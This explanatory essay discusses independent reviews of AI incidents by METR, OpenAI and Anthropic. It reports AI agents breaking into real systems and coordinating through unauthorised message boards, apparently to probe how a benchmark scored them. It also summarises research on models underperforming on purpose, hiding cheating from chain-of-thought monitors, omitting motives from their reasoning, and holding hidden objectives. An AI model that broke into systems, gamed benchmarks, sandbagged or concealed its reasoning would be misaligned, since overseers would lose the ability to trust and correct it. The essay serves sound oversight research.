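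The two reports differ more in what they cover. OpenAI set out to explain why its precautions had failed, which METR had agreed not to examine. METR concentrated on how the agents reasoned and worked together. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and said little about the company's own decisions. He found METR's account of the agents far more alarming.

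Agreement between METR and OpenAI is weaker evidence than agreement between independent investigators would be, because OpenAI supplied METR's records and drew on METR's findings for its own analysis. However, METR's investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI also had the security company CrowdStrike check its main findings.

OpenAI also chose the period that METR's account covers, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence comes from the last week. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to break into its systems after 13 July. The agreed questions did not cover whether the July attack belonged to a wider pattern or how training had led to it. METR's finding about motive therefore applies to one week and may not hold for what the agents did in May.

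### What "independent" can mean

People may call a review independent because the reviewer has no stake in the result, has all the evidence, or uses methods that could reveal a problem if there were one, but none of these guarantees the others.

METR doesn't sell Claude, so in October it had much less reason than Anthropic to want a reassuring answer. But it had only one document to work from, and it had doubts about the methods. It also had some stake of its own. In their August report, Wijk and colleagues admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again affected some of their choices in drafting and negotiating cuts. They stand by their conclusions. Their admission helps readers see where to be careful, perhaps more with the tone than with the numbers.

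OpenAI had an obvious stake and more of the evidence than anyone else, but its first search was a poor guide to what the agents had done. It looked for signs of the attack and gave METR about 285 transcripts. Nearly all agents selected that way will have taken part, so the transcripts couldn't show what share of agents joined. After METR noted in its second draft that the records were incomplete, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board, which produced 1,196 transcripts. About 58 per cent of all the agents that used the board joined the attack. Among the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours beforehand and were still active, more than 90 per cent did.

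A good method can work even when its user has a stake in the result and the evidence is incomplete. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched their transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the messages, but only a bit over 90 per cent of the activity, because many transcripts had gaps. These figures are rough because the sample was small. If the investigators had found 91 of the 100 actions, for example, the true share could be anywhere from about 84 to 95 per cent. An OpenAI employee could have run the same check and got much the same answer, and the check would be pointless if the evidence were already known to be complete.

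### Outputs, reasoning and internals

In October METR had a developer's description of its models. In August it could see the models' actions and reasoning but couldn't run the main model. It didn't look inside a model in either review. Researchers have studied how much difference each level of access makes, usually by giving a model a secret and asking auditors to find it.

Outputs alone often aren't enough to evaluate a model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues describe a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which one team trained some models to do badly on purpose and another team tried to identify them. Tests that used only outputs failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that examined internals were more promising but not reliable. Further training on a single correct example restored the full ability of the models trained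 to do badly, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

Reading a model's reasoning can make its misbehaviour much easier to detect. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one OpenAI model to monitor another for two kinds of cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought and 60 per cent when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers trained the monitored model to avoid reasoning that the monitor flagged, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning.

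Reasoning can also be incomplete without any such training. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints into questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. METR's inference about motive is safer than these figures suggest, because it rests on what many agents did and wrote over several days. The figures are a bigger problem for anyone who takes an agent's silence about a motive as evidence that it had none.

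The best-known result in favour of deeper access comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic had trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated raters used in training would score highly, and four teams tried to discover this. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send prompts and read replies, failed. Because the successful teams had both the internals and the training data, we can't tell from this result how much the internals contributed.

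A larger experiment in 2026 makes examining a model's internals look less decisive. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI investigator examine them with various tools. Tools for examining internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that sent the model many different prompts. Examining internals avoids the limit that Moore proved for questioning from outside, but it helps only as far as the auditor can interpret them.

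### More access, more redactions

More access has tended to come with more company control over what METR may publish. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could read the model's raw chain of thought and use a version without the usual guardrails (METR, 2026). In return, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publishing its account.

Anthropic announced a broader offer on 15 October. It had started giving six METR staff company computers, a place to work and nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team. 春夏冬 (2026) also reports, in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

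Anthropic could still remove confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR knew far more than it had for the October review, but its readers had to take more of the result on trust.

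The extra evidence didn't remove all the uncertainty either. METR writes that much of what Anthropic cut had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. In a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. More data might settle that, provided both sides define the threshold the same way.

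### Judging one's own product

A developer that finds a serious fault in its model may have to delay a release or explain itself to customers, so it has a reason to stop looking too soon. Outside reviewers can help even when a developer is looking honestly. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and it reported three. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR had not yet discovered anything itself, but Anthropic had gone back to its files because METR was going to read them.

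Reviewers can also reject an argument that the developer finds convincing. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR then updated its review, anticipating changes to the public report. Longino would recognise this as criticism, although the two sides did part of it in private.

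The main reason not to rely too heavily on the reviewers is that they depend on the developer. OpenAI chose the period that METR could investigate, supplied all the records, and limited the published report to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than a hundred. OpenAI also added a question to METR's six, about whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair, since about a third of the benchmark's tasks were impossible, but the answer might take some of the blame off the company. Some readers thought that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could cut material from it and could decline to invite METR back.

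Outsiders also need a developer's help to understand what they are reading. At first, Wijk and colleagues thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. OpenAI's staff could probably have made the same mistake, but they would have had more time to correct it than the reviewers' six days.

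Air-crash investigators face the same problem, because the people who understand an aircraft best usually work for its manufacturer. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board lets the manufacturer help gather the facts but writes the analysis itself, and it can compel companies to produce evidence. METR, which can only ask for evidence, has called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least check the company's own investigation. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to take part in the same exercise, which should make it less dependent on the goodwill of any one of them.

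A second team could reread the Hugging Face transcripts with a model from a different company. If that team also found that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the benchmark scored them, METR's finding would be less likely to result from GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to interpret events from the agents' point of view. OpenAI would have to agree to share the transcripts.
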